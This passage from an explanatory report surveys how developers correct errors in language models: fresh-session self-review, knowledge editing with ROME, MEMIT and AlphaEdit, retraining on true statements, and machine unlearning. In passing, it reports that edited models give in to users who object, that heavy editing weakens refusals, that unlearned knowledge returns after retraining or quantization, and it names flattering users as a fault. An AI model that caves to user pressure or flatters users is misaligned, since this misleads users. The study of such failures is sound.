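The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review was too small to distinguish from chance. The first version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but Song later excluded one run of same-session reviews because most of its text also appeared in the script that wrote the results file.

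Even the remaining difference is uncertain, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and the difference in language could have affected both the reviews and the scoring. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, which is probably the more important result for an overseer.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) provides more evidence that surrounding text makes checking worse. It reports that two reasoning models checked their work less often when given long additional input. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to their reasoning improved their answers, and it helped more when the researchers had removed the extra input.

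### Choosing a way to check

An outside check is the best choice where one exists. According to Chen and colleagues, models that succeed in correcting themselves have usually had outside help, such as a tool or the result of running their code. They also cite a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models could not find errors but could repair them once told where they were. A failing test or a mismatch with a source can show where the error is. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, giving GPT-3.5 its own guess about the error's location lowered its correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5%.

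Without an outside check, one review in the same session is a reasonable start, especially with a reasoning model. For a second review, a fresh session is better. The user can paste in the answer and any facts needed to judge it, leave out the earlier discussion, and name what to check. Song reviewed the paper itself this way. One fresh session found 15 errors but missed the invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references. Another session found those when it focused on the references.

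Asking the model why it made a mistake is less useful. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of an error did not always match how accurate and confident the model was in other sessions.

Developers can also train for self-correction. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on problems where the model had to continue from deliberately flawed reasoning. The training improved recovery without lowering accuracy on normal problems, but the best version solved only 24% of the problems that began with flawed reasoning. As with disputed answers, an overseer should try the chosen method on right answers as well as wrong ones.

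## Editing a single fact in the weights

If an error is in a model's weights, correcting it in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. A developer, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, can use knowledge editing to change that one fact in the weights. This avoids retraining the model, and the edited model answers as quickly as before. Most methods depend on an assumption about where a model stores its facts.

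### The layer as a store

A language model alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested whether attention or the feed-forward layers matter more for recalling a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time from the run without noise.

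Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of the feed-forward layers there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for the output of attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve the model's stored facts about a subject.

Each of these layers has two matrices. The first helps turn the state of the token into a list of numbers called a key, k, which identifies the subject. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce another list called a value, Wk, which carries what the model associates with that subject. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.) To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor has to find the tower's key and change W so that this key produces a different value.

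### The rank-one update

The method that Meng and colleagues built on this idea is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁).

Here k₁ is the subject's key and v₁ is the value the layer should return for it after the edit. The layer currently returns Wk₁, so the edit has to change the output by v₁ − Wk₁. C is a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text point in each direction, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

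The new matrix maps k₁ to exactly v₁. Of all the matrices that do this, ROME uses the one that changes the values of the other keys least, measured by squared error. C records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction, and ROME changes the matrix less along the directions used most.

To get k₁, the program runs the subject's name through the model after 50 different snippets of random text and averages the resulting keys. It finds v₁ by repeatedly adjusting a value to make the model complete the prompt with "Rome". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

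### A worked example

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that C is the identity matrix, which means that ordinary keys use both directions equally. C then drops out of the formula. For any other key k, the share of the change that it receives is

share = k₁ᵀk / k₁ᵀk₁,

which measures how far k points in the same direction as the edited key.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), and the first number of a value stands for "Paris" and the second for "Rome". Before the edit, W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so the tower's key returns (1, 0), or Paris. The edit should make the key return (0, 1), or Rome, and the formula gives a new matrix with the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

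| Key | Share of the change | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 100% | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 28% | (0.76, 0) | (0.48, 0.28) |
| (0, 1) | 0% | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The direct question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" produces the edited key, so the answer is Rome. A question that describes the tower without naming it might produce the key (0.6, 0.8), which receives 60% of the change, so its value becomes a mixture of Rome and Paris. At (0.28, 0.96), Paris still outweighs Rome in the mixture. In a real model, later layers turn such mixtures into answers, so receiving 60% of the change does not mean that 60% of the answers change.

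Many consequences of a fact belong to a different subject. If someone asks what there is to see in Paris, the model looks up Paris, whose key may have very little in common with the Eiffel Tower's. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) acknowledges a simple case of this. Changing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which needs a separate edit.

The formula also applies the edit in the same way to consequences of the new fact and to unrelated facts. If (0.6, 0.8) is the key of the Tokyo Tower, the same 60% of the change is damage, because it moves the Tokyo Tower part of the way to Rome. Extending the edit's reach to more of its consequences therefore risks changing unrelated facts too.

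### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. It computes the update that best fits all the new values while disturbing a sample of existing keys as little as possible. Its developers report that it can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods.

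*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects other facts more strictly. It collects the keys of facts that should not change, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component (their null space), and restricts the update to those directions. A protected key therefore receives almost none of the change.

In the two-dimensional example, ROME adds the change v₁ − Wk₁ multiplied by the row (1, 0). To protect the key (0.6, 0.8), AlphaEdit would in effect use the row (1, −0.75). The edited key still receives the whole change, since 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1, and the protected key receives none of it, since 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. This is the right result if the protected key came from a question about the Tokyo Tower. If it came from an indirect question about the Eiffel Tower, AlphaEdit would leave the error in place for that question.

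*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of the published scores. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the model preferred the new answer to the old one 99.3% of the time, and 93.4% of the time on reworded prompts. But its score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so AlphaEdit does not protect everything an editor would want to keep unchanged. Performance held through 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Heavy editing also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusals of unsafe requests, and AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer model families.

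### Consequences and conversations

Early tests of editing checked whether a model gave the new answer to the edited prompt and to a paraphrase of it, and whether its unrelated answers stayed the same. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two later benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, which tested whether an edit also changed related facts. On RippleEdits, prominent methods did not consistently change related facts. MQuAKE uses questions that combine several facts, such as which country the Eiffel Tower's city is in.

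Newer methods still do badly on these questions. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B edited with AlphaEdit answered 14.0% of two-step questions and 5.0% of four-step questions correctly. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 31.3% and 13.5%.

An edit can also fail to hold within a single conversation. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, took 50 facts they had successfully edited in Llama-2-7B-chat with MEMIT. GPT-4 then played a user who approached each fact through related topics, without stating the new answer. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model went back to the old answer, typically after giving the new one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. The model still had the information that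 Dawkins was a biologist, and when the conversation turned to his biology, its answers about who had written the book became confused.

Human annotators also found obvious fabrications in 78% of the conversations, including a claim that the United Kingdom borders China. Llama-2-7B-chat presumably made things up before the edits too, so it is unclear how many of the fabrications the editing caused.

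Open disagreement was more damaging. With no earlier conversation, models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the new answer to the direct prompt 99.9% of the time. When the user questioned the answer, or objected and suggested the old one, the rate fell to 16.9% for ROME and 24.2% for MEMIT. For a method that put the new fact in the prompt instead of the weights, it fell from 99.7% to 1.3%. The models may have been giving in to the user, as unedited models often do, so the result doesn't show that the old fact had survived particularly well in the weights.

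Li and colleagues tested whether edited models state the new answer and then deny it without any pressure from a user. They asked about each edited fact directly and with a multiple-choice question, which offered the old and new answers and told the model to describe the subject first. With AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself on at least one of the two questions for nearly 30% of the edits.

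They argue that this is a flaw in the whole approach of overwriting isolated facts. As evidence, they made an unedited Qwen model begin its reply with the new fact, and it went on to contradict the fact 95.6% of the time. But the fact was false and the model's weights hadn't changed, so the model was correcting an error that the researchers had planted in its output, which is usually what a user would want. Edits that reflected plausible real changes provide better evidence, and there the rate of self-contradiction still reached 33.7% for one method.

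### Why published scores were too high

Developers often reported success rates above 95%, which seems inconsistent with these results. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced much of the gap to how researchers had tested their edits. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and used editing to correct the ones that a model got wrong. On average across six methods, Llama-2-7B-chat then answered 38.5% of those questions correctly, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Two methods that store edits in added memory modules lowered the average, while ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

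One cause was teacher forcing. Suppose the edited model is asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and starts its answer with "Carlos", when the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola". Under teacher forcing, the test marks "Carlos" as wrong but replaces it with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word, so the model may well produce "Coppola" and score half marks. In free generation, the model has to continue from "Carlos", as it would in use.

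The usual tests were also lenient in cutting off each answer at the length of the right one and giving credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues changed these features separately for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 of the questions. The table arranges their results so that each column keeps the changes in the columns before it. The figures are success rates in percent, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

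| Method | Usual test | Instructions before the question | Free generation | Another model judges the answer | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE (added memory) | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE (added memory) | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

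Free generation lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points, and letting the model finish its own answer lowered it by 22.7. The latter change caused the largest drop for every method except GRACE. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the answer. The final column therefore reflects both facts that the edit failed to change and damage to the model's ability to finish a sentence. An overseer needs to know about both, but only the unchanged facts are corrected errors that persisted.

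Edits also interfere with each other. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Models edited with FT-M averaged about 40%. In a smaller test with MEMIT, each new batch of edits damaged the earlier ones.

### Negated questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* whether edited models had learned a fact or only a link between two names. In one test, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, then had the edited model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", for which anything except English would be correct.

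On one set of facts, Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. The researchers also reversed the test by editing in the negated statement. After an edit saying that the actress's language was *not* English, the model completed the ordinary prompt with "English" 83.0% of the time.

The result is less surprising given how these methods work. A model reads from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. Both prompts therefore produce the same key and receive the whole change, and any difference has to come from later in the computation. This also makes it hard to retract a fact, because the formula requires a new value to insert, and an attempt to insert "not English" may insert "English".

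The paper's figures don't support its claim that all nine methods it tested "collapse entirely" on all four sets of facts. On one set, AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 65.4% of the ordinary prompts and only 4.2% of the negated ones. The negation test also has no matched control. Unedited models may handle "is not" badly too, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

In a second test, the edited models had to label the new fact true or false. On the set where AlphaEdit had scored 95.6%, Llama labeled 76.5% of the edited statements true. Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 86.0% of the direct prompts but labeled only 31.2% of the statements true. Together, the tests show that producing the new answer is weak evidence that a model will treat it as a fact, though how weak depends on the model and the facts.

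### How developers have responded

Developers seem to have responded mainly with new methods. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) presents GEdit, which loosens its limits on the update for facts that are hard to change and tightens them for easy ones. After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, made one at a time, GEdit scored 99.6% on the edited prompts and 93.0% on paraphrases, while AlphaEdit failed. AlphaEdit had done well in Suresh and Hariharan's study with 2,000 edits made in batches of 100, so its stability seems to depend on batching.

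These scores show that edits can last, but not that the standard tests capture an edit's consequences. Some developers have also changed their tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, gives results for both forced and free generation. Another option is to train the model on whole documents that treat the new fact as true, which gives it more to learn from than one altered value.

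Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, doubt that better formulas will be enough. A model's internal states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts a state by an amount c along a direction, its relative size is

R = √n × |c| / σ,

where n is the number of sampled states and σ/√n is the typical size of the model's own activity in that direction. Where σ is tiny, even a very small shift can overwhelm what was there. In the tenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest σ was about 40 million times the smallest.

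For ROME, larger relative shifts were associated with worse scores on all four measures, but for AlphaEdit there was no reliable relationship. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and it doesn't show that a model uses its weakest directions.

### Keeping edits outside the weights

The main alternative is to store corrections as text and leave the weights unchanged. When a question arrives, a program searches the store for relevant corrections and adds them to the context. Ren and colleagues compared several editing methods with one such retrieval system, SCR, apparently from their own research group. They had the models generate answers freely and used another model to judge them.

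In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a single AlphaEdit edit produced the new answer 43% of the time, compared with 85% for SCR. On questions that depended on the new fact, such as reversed relations, AlphaEdit scored 8.9% and SCR scored 41.9%. After a long series of edits, AlphaEdit scored 7.6% on those questions, SCR scored 45.3%, and ROME scored zero.

The reasoning that helps a model catch its own mistakes may also help it undo an edit. Ren and colleagues describe cases where the edited model was ready to give the new answer, but its written reasoning brought back the old fact. In other cases, the model made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

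Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found a similar gap on multi-step questions from MQuAKE. With one edit, Llama-2-7B answered 15.0% of the questions correctly using MEMIT, and between 33.6% and 49.7% using three retrieval systems. With all the edits applied at once, accuracy fell to 2.3% for MEMIT and to between 17.3% and 38.1% for the retrieval systems.

Retrieval is therefore the better choice in most of these comparisons, but it still misses more than half the consequences. It works by putting a correction in the context, so it also has the weaknesses of other corrections made there. The search may fail to find the right entry, and the 1.3% result from Ma and colleagues suggests that a user's objection can easily override a fact supplied in the prompt. Retrieval also slows each answer, because the system has to search the store and the model has more to read. An edit takes longer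 to make but doesn't slow the answers.

### When to edit, and how to tell that it failed

An edit is a reasonable choice for a few isolated facts that users will mostly ask about directly, when a retrieval step would be too slow or impractical. It suits a model that gives short answers better than one that reasons at length. Keeping a copy of the original weights makes it possible to apply all the edits to them in one batch, which is probably safer than repeatedly editing an edited model. For a fact with many consequences, or a growing list of facts, a store of corrections is better, and further training is another option. The evidence comes from fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters in the study by Ren and colleagues, so it is uncertain how well edits would work in a frontier model.

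To test an edit, the editor should let the model write freely and read past the point where the right answer appears. Signs of failure include a new answer followed by a denial, a repetition or a stray false claim, and a reasoning trace that returns to the old fact. If the model gives the new answer to a negated question, or for a similar but unedited subject, the edit has probably linked the new answer to the name instead of changing the fact. If the model gives the old answer to a reversed or multi-step question, the edit hasn't carried over to the facts that follow from the new one.

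The editor should ask the unedited model the same questions. If it also fails on negation or multi-step questions, the edit didn't cause those failures. After each new batch of edits, the editor should retest the earlier ones, along with some ordinary tasks and requests the model ought to refuse.

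## Retraining on true statements

A developer who knows that a model has learned something false can also train it further on ordinary text. The new text can omit the false claim, in the hope that the error fades, or it can state the truth. Neither approach requires knowing where the model stores the fact.

Tian and Rizoiu compared the two and tested the results with a game called Guess the Capital. After training on true statements, models that had learned false capitals were more likely to give the correct capital than the false one when asked directly, but they could no longer play the game.

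### How the game works

The experiment first trains a model on many short statements, some of which name a wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A control model trains on the same number of statements, in the same positions and from the same templates, but with the true capitals. Neither set of statements mentions the game.

The game has a board of eight city cards, which show the true capital, the false one from the training text and six others. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. For each question, the program also runs a version with the other four cities and combines the two results to cancel out any general preference for "true" or "false".

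A fixed rule then picks a card. Each city has its own pattern of right answers, and the rule picks the city whose pattern differs from the model's answers in the fewest places. Any two patterns differ in exactly four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the pick. The table shows three of the eight cities on an invented board.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
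| Paris (true) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Berlin (false) | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rome (neither) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| The model's answers | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Questions 3 to 6 have different right answers depending on whether the capital is Paris or Berlin. The model answers two of them as if the capital were Paris and two as if it were Berlin, and it also gets question 2 wrong. Its answers differ from the expected answers on three questions for Paris, three for Berlin and only one for Rome, so the rule picks Rome. A partial belief in Berlin can therefore make the rule pick a city that seems unrelated. Questions 1, 2 and 7 help distinguish partial belief from general confusion, because their right answers are the same for Paris and Berlin.

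Before any correction, training on false statements affected direct comparisons much more than it affected the game. In eight models trained on 1,000 false statements per country, the false capital won 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, it came up on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than in the controls.

False statements could also affect the game when the model passed the direct test. With half as many false statements, a small Qwen model still preferred the true capital on the direct test in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

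### What the correction did

The main correction experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about 11 countries with false statements that assigned each country the capital of another in the set. They then trained both the model and the control on the true statements for 2,048 updates.

The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, they reached it on 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. The controls given the same correction reached it on 88.4% of boards.

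The models that Tian and Rizoiu tested scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game before the correction, and their ability to play it collapsed during the correction. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it, which makes it sound as though the decisions were already wrong.

Further training of any kind might have caused some of the loss. To allow for this, Tian and Rizoiu gave copies of each model the same amount of "replay", which is further training on text that leaves out the target countries. They then calculated a difference in differences:

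effect of history = (P corrected − P replayed) − (C corrected − C replayed).

P is the game accuracy of the model that started with false capitals, and C is the accuracy of its control. The first bracket compares correction with an equal amount of other training. Subtracting the second bracket removes any harm the true statements did to the control, which had nothing to unlearn. The results in the three runs were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. In the run with the smallest difference, replay must also have lowered accuracy, because the published ranges imply that accuracy after replay was about 62% at most.

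### Lost competence or a surviving belief

The false capitals came up on only 25 of the game's 825 boards, compared with about 103 expected from random picking. They should have come up often if the corrected models had still believed in them. On 696 boards, the game ended on a wrong card even though the model preferred the true capital in all five direct comparisons.

The models had mostly lost the ability to answer yes-or-no questions. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. On questions that put the true and false capitals on the same side, they were right 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected controls. There is little sign that the false belief influenced their answers. But 39.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the answers were not purely random.

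The weights may still hold the information after a collapse like this. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new people whose answers resembled only those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and later declined slowly.

They explain the collapse with a simplified model in which each fact has a key,

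key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part.

When the new answers all lie in the same region, training pushes the internal states of old and new facts in a common direction, at a speed proportional to α. This shift favours the new answers and hides the old ones, but it barely changes the differences between old facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, the normalization step, which keeps internal states at a fixed size, helps reverse the shift. In a small transformer, removing the shift eliminated the collapse.

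Nobody has tested this account on Guess the Capital. It might explain why the correction didn't harm the controls, since they already predicted the true statements well and the training would have changed them less. If the ability was only hidden, more training might restore it, but an overseer shouldn't rely on that.

### How far the result extends

The evidence for the collapse comes from one small model and three runs, each with a different set of 11 countries. Tian and Rizoiu planned nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact. In six, the models couldn't play the game well enough even before false training. In two of the remaining three, some of the controls also lost the ability, so only the Qwen experiment on capitals can link the loss to the earlier false training.

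Results were much better in a variant with the same model, where the false training kept 465 true statements about each country alongside 1,000 false ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and their game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The difference in differences ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so the earlier false training had no consistent effect. The variant also used different boards and less precise arithmetic, so the true statements may not be the only reason for the better results.

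Even there, some traces of the error remained after correction. The corrected models preferred the true capitals by a much smaller margin than the controls did. When prompted to use the false capital, they chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the controls.

Leaving out the false text did not remove the error. In the same variant, replay increased the answers that began with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. In single runs with larger models, 11 of 12 sentences from Llama and all 12 from Gemma still asserted the false capital after training on fresh background text. None did after training on true corrections, and the false capitals did not return during another 512,000 tokens of unrelated training. Adding true statements therefore works much better than just continuing to train without the false text, although it can damage other abilities.

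*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact also turned some correct answers wrong up to five links away in a network of related facts. Mixing older material into the training helps, but only for the facts that material covers. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), the model lost about 25% of its originally correct answers about past years for facts the older material left out.

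### The story of the arson arrests

Unlike a country's capital, which is a single value, misinformation often combines a number with an explanation. Tian and Rizoiu also studied Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and that 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

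The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. The false passages made up only 1.76% of the training text. They asked each copy 12 questions about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. Across three runs, 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

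Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so an overseer who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

When asked directly for the number of people charged, the models trained on the false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training but in only 3 of 48 by the end. Tian and Rizoiu checked whether each reply would lead to a wrong decision under a rule with a threshold of 50 or 100, both well above the true figure of 24. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 as 183 became less common. Many of the replies that had given 183 now gave 133, which is also above both thresholds. However, the models trained on neutral text also reached 68 wrong decisions, so the false posts caused only some of them.

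To find out what had taught the models the arrest story, the researchers rewrote the posts in four versions, pairing each of the two numbers with each of the two legal descriptions. The table shows how often models trained on each version asserted arson arrests and how often they gave the number 183, with 12 answers per row.

| Number in the training text | Legal description | Answers asserting arson arrests (%) | Answers giving 183 (%) |
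|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7 | 41.7 |

The model learned the false account from the description, and the number made little difference. A developer who replaced 183 with 24 but kept "arrested for arson" would correct the figure and leave the false account in place. The samples are small, but the description had this effect in all three runs.

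Nobody corrected these models after the false training. The number faded while they were still training on the same material, so the study shows that a model can keep repeating a story after the number in it fades, but not that the story would survive a correction. Models trained on the corrected posts usually avoided the arrest story, but half of their answers gave a wrong number of charges, often 14.

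### Removing what a document taught

Developers can also try to remove an error from the weights without adding the truth, an approach called machine unlearning. Researchers usually judge the result against a model trained from scratch on the same text without the unwanted documents. Retraining a large model for every correction would cost too much, so most methods try to approximate that model.

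In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals that are both called "unlearning". Untraining removes the influence of particular documents. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from other documents. If a thousand web pages repeat a false claim and a developer perfectly removes the influence of ten, the model's answer may not change.

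What the model says once the error is gone also matters for corrections. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on false claims about 50 well-known people, then tried to remove those claims without supplying the true facts. In one version, training on the false claims lowered the model's accuracy on facts about these people from 65.8% to 45.7%. Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely, lowered it further to 35.3%, while negative preference optimization (NPO) instead raised it to 63.4%.

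Gradient ascent keeps pushing with the same strength however unlikely the text has become. NPO multiplies the push by

2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where r is the current probability of a token divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. At the start r is 1, and so is the multiplier. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 once the token is a tenth as likely as before. NPO therefore eases off as the error disappears, which may explain why it does less damage.

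NPO recovered 73% of the facts that the model had known before the false training and then got wrong. Gradient ascent recovered 21%, and for another 66% the model gave a different wrong answer. *CURaTE* (2026) warns about the same problem, that a model can pass a test for avoiding one false answer by giving another.

Rezaei and colleagues tested NPO under favourable conditions, confining both the training on falsehoods and the unlearning to the same small set of added weights. NPO also needed the model to know the truth already, and it worked best on the kinds of fact that the original model knew well. In a harsher test, they inserted the people's names into unrelated passages, which lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 30.9%. None of the three methods they tried raised accuracy above 32.4%.

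### Removing scientific claims

Removing retracted claims from a model is a natural use for unlearning. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) collected claims from papers in a training corpus, including 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about each claim, used one set for unlearning and tested the model on both.

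One unlearning method combines gradient ascent on the unwanted answers with ordinary training on answers to keep. It reduced OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on the questions used for unlearning from 87.9% to 44.6%, but on the reworded questions only from 84.6% to 78.5%. The method mostly suppressed answers to particular questions and left the claim in the model.

This pattern held in most tests, but not all. When the researchers swapped the two sets, OLMo's accuracy on the questions not used for unlearning fell from 87.9% to 54.9%. A version of NPO made Llama-3-8B fail on both sets, with accuracy as low as 12.8% on the reworded questions, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped from 64.8% to 51.1%. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so a model that had completely forgotten a claim would still get some right by chance. Making a model forget a claim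 also wouldn't teach it that a journal had retracted the paper.

### Why removed knowledge comes back

Removed knowledge often returns after a little more training. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, removed a set of abstracts and computer code from a six-billion-parameter model and then trained it once on the same material. For several removal methods, accuracy on that material returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. Some of this recovery may be new learning, because a model that had never seen the text would also learn something from it. Training on other text also restored the knowledge, but more slowly. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed permanent, and describe that outcome as exceptionally hard to achieve.

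Harmless text can restore forgotten knowledge even when it is about a different subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of some fictional authors. They then trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions about different authors, worded like the questions whose answers it had forgotten. For example, after removing the name of an author born in Kuwait City, they would ask for the full name of one born in Taipei. The similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the names. In one comparison, they brought the names back after a few updates, while the other facts restored none.

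Yoon and colleagues found that retraining on texts related to the unlearned material restored only slightly more of it than retraining on less relevant texts, once every text received the same number of updates. Shared subject matter had been reported as the main cause in an earlier benchmark, but its more relevant texts had also received more training. On a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much unlearned material as passages about the character. Rewording the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning made their answers less likely to return.

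Further training can restore removed information, and *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, can too. A developer should therefore test the version that people will use, after the last round of training and compression.

### Leaving out, adding or removing

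Leaving out false text works best before the model has been trained on it, and does little once the model has learned the error. If the developer has a copy of the model from before the false training, training that copy on true statements is probably safer than correcting the later model. The controls in Guess the Capital were in effect trained this way, and they kept both the facts and the game. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also presents filtering the original training text as a safeguard that is harder to undo by later tampering.

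Adding true statements is the better choice when the developer knows the truth and can't revert the model. The statements should correct the explanation as well as the number and vary in wording, because ordinary fine-tuning can otherwise miss some phrasings. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) found that after a single update, a small Qwen model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded prompts on one benchmark. It also makes sense to mix in older material that covers neighbouring facts, and to compare how well the model makes decisions before and after the correction.

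Removal suits information that the model shouldn't have, such as private data, where there is no true statement to replace it. It can also correct an error if the developer can identify the false documents and the model answered correctly before it was trained on them. In that case NPO is better than gradient ascent, and the developer should check that the correct answer has returned, since the model may now give a different false answer.

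## Correcting behaviour with human-feedback training

Many faults in a language model are problems of behaviour, such as flattering users or helping with dangerous requests. Developers can't fix these by replacing a single wrong fact, and usually correct them with human-feedback training instead.

### How developers patch a behaviour

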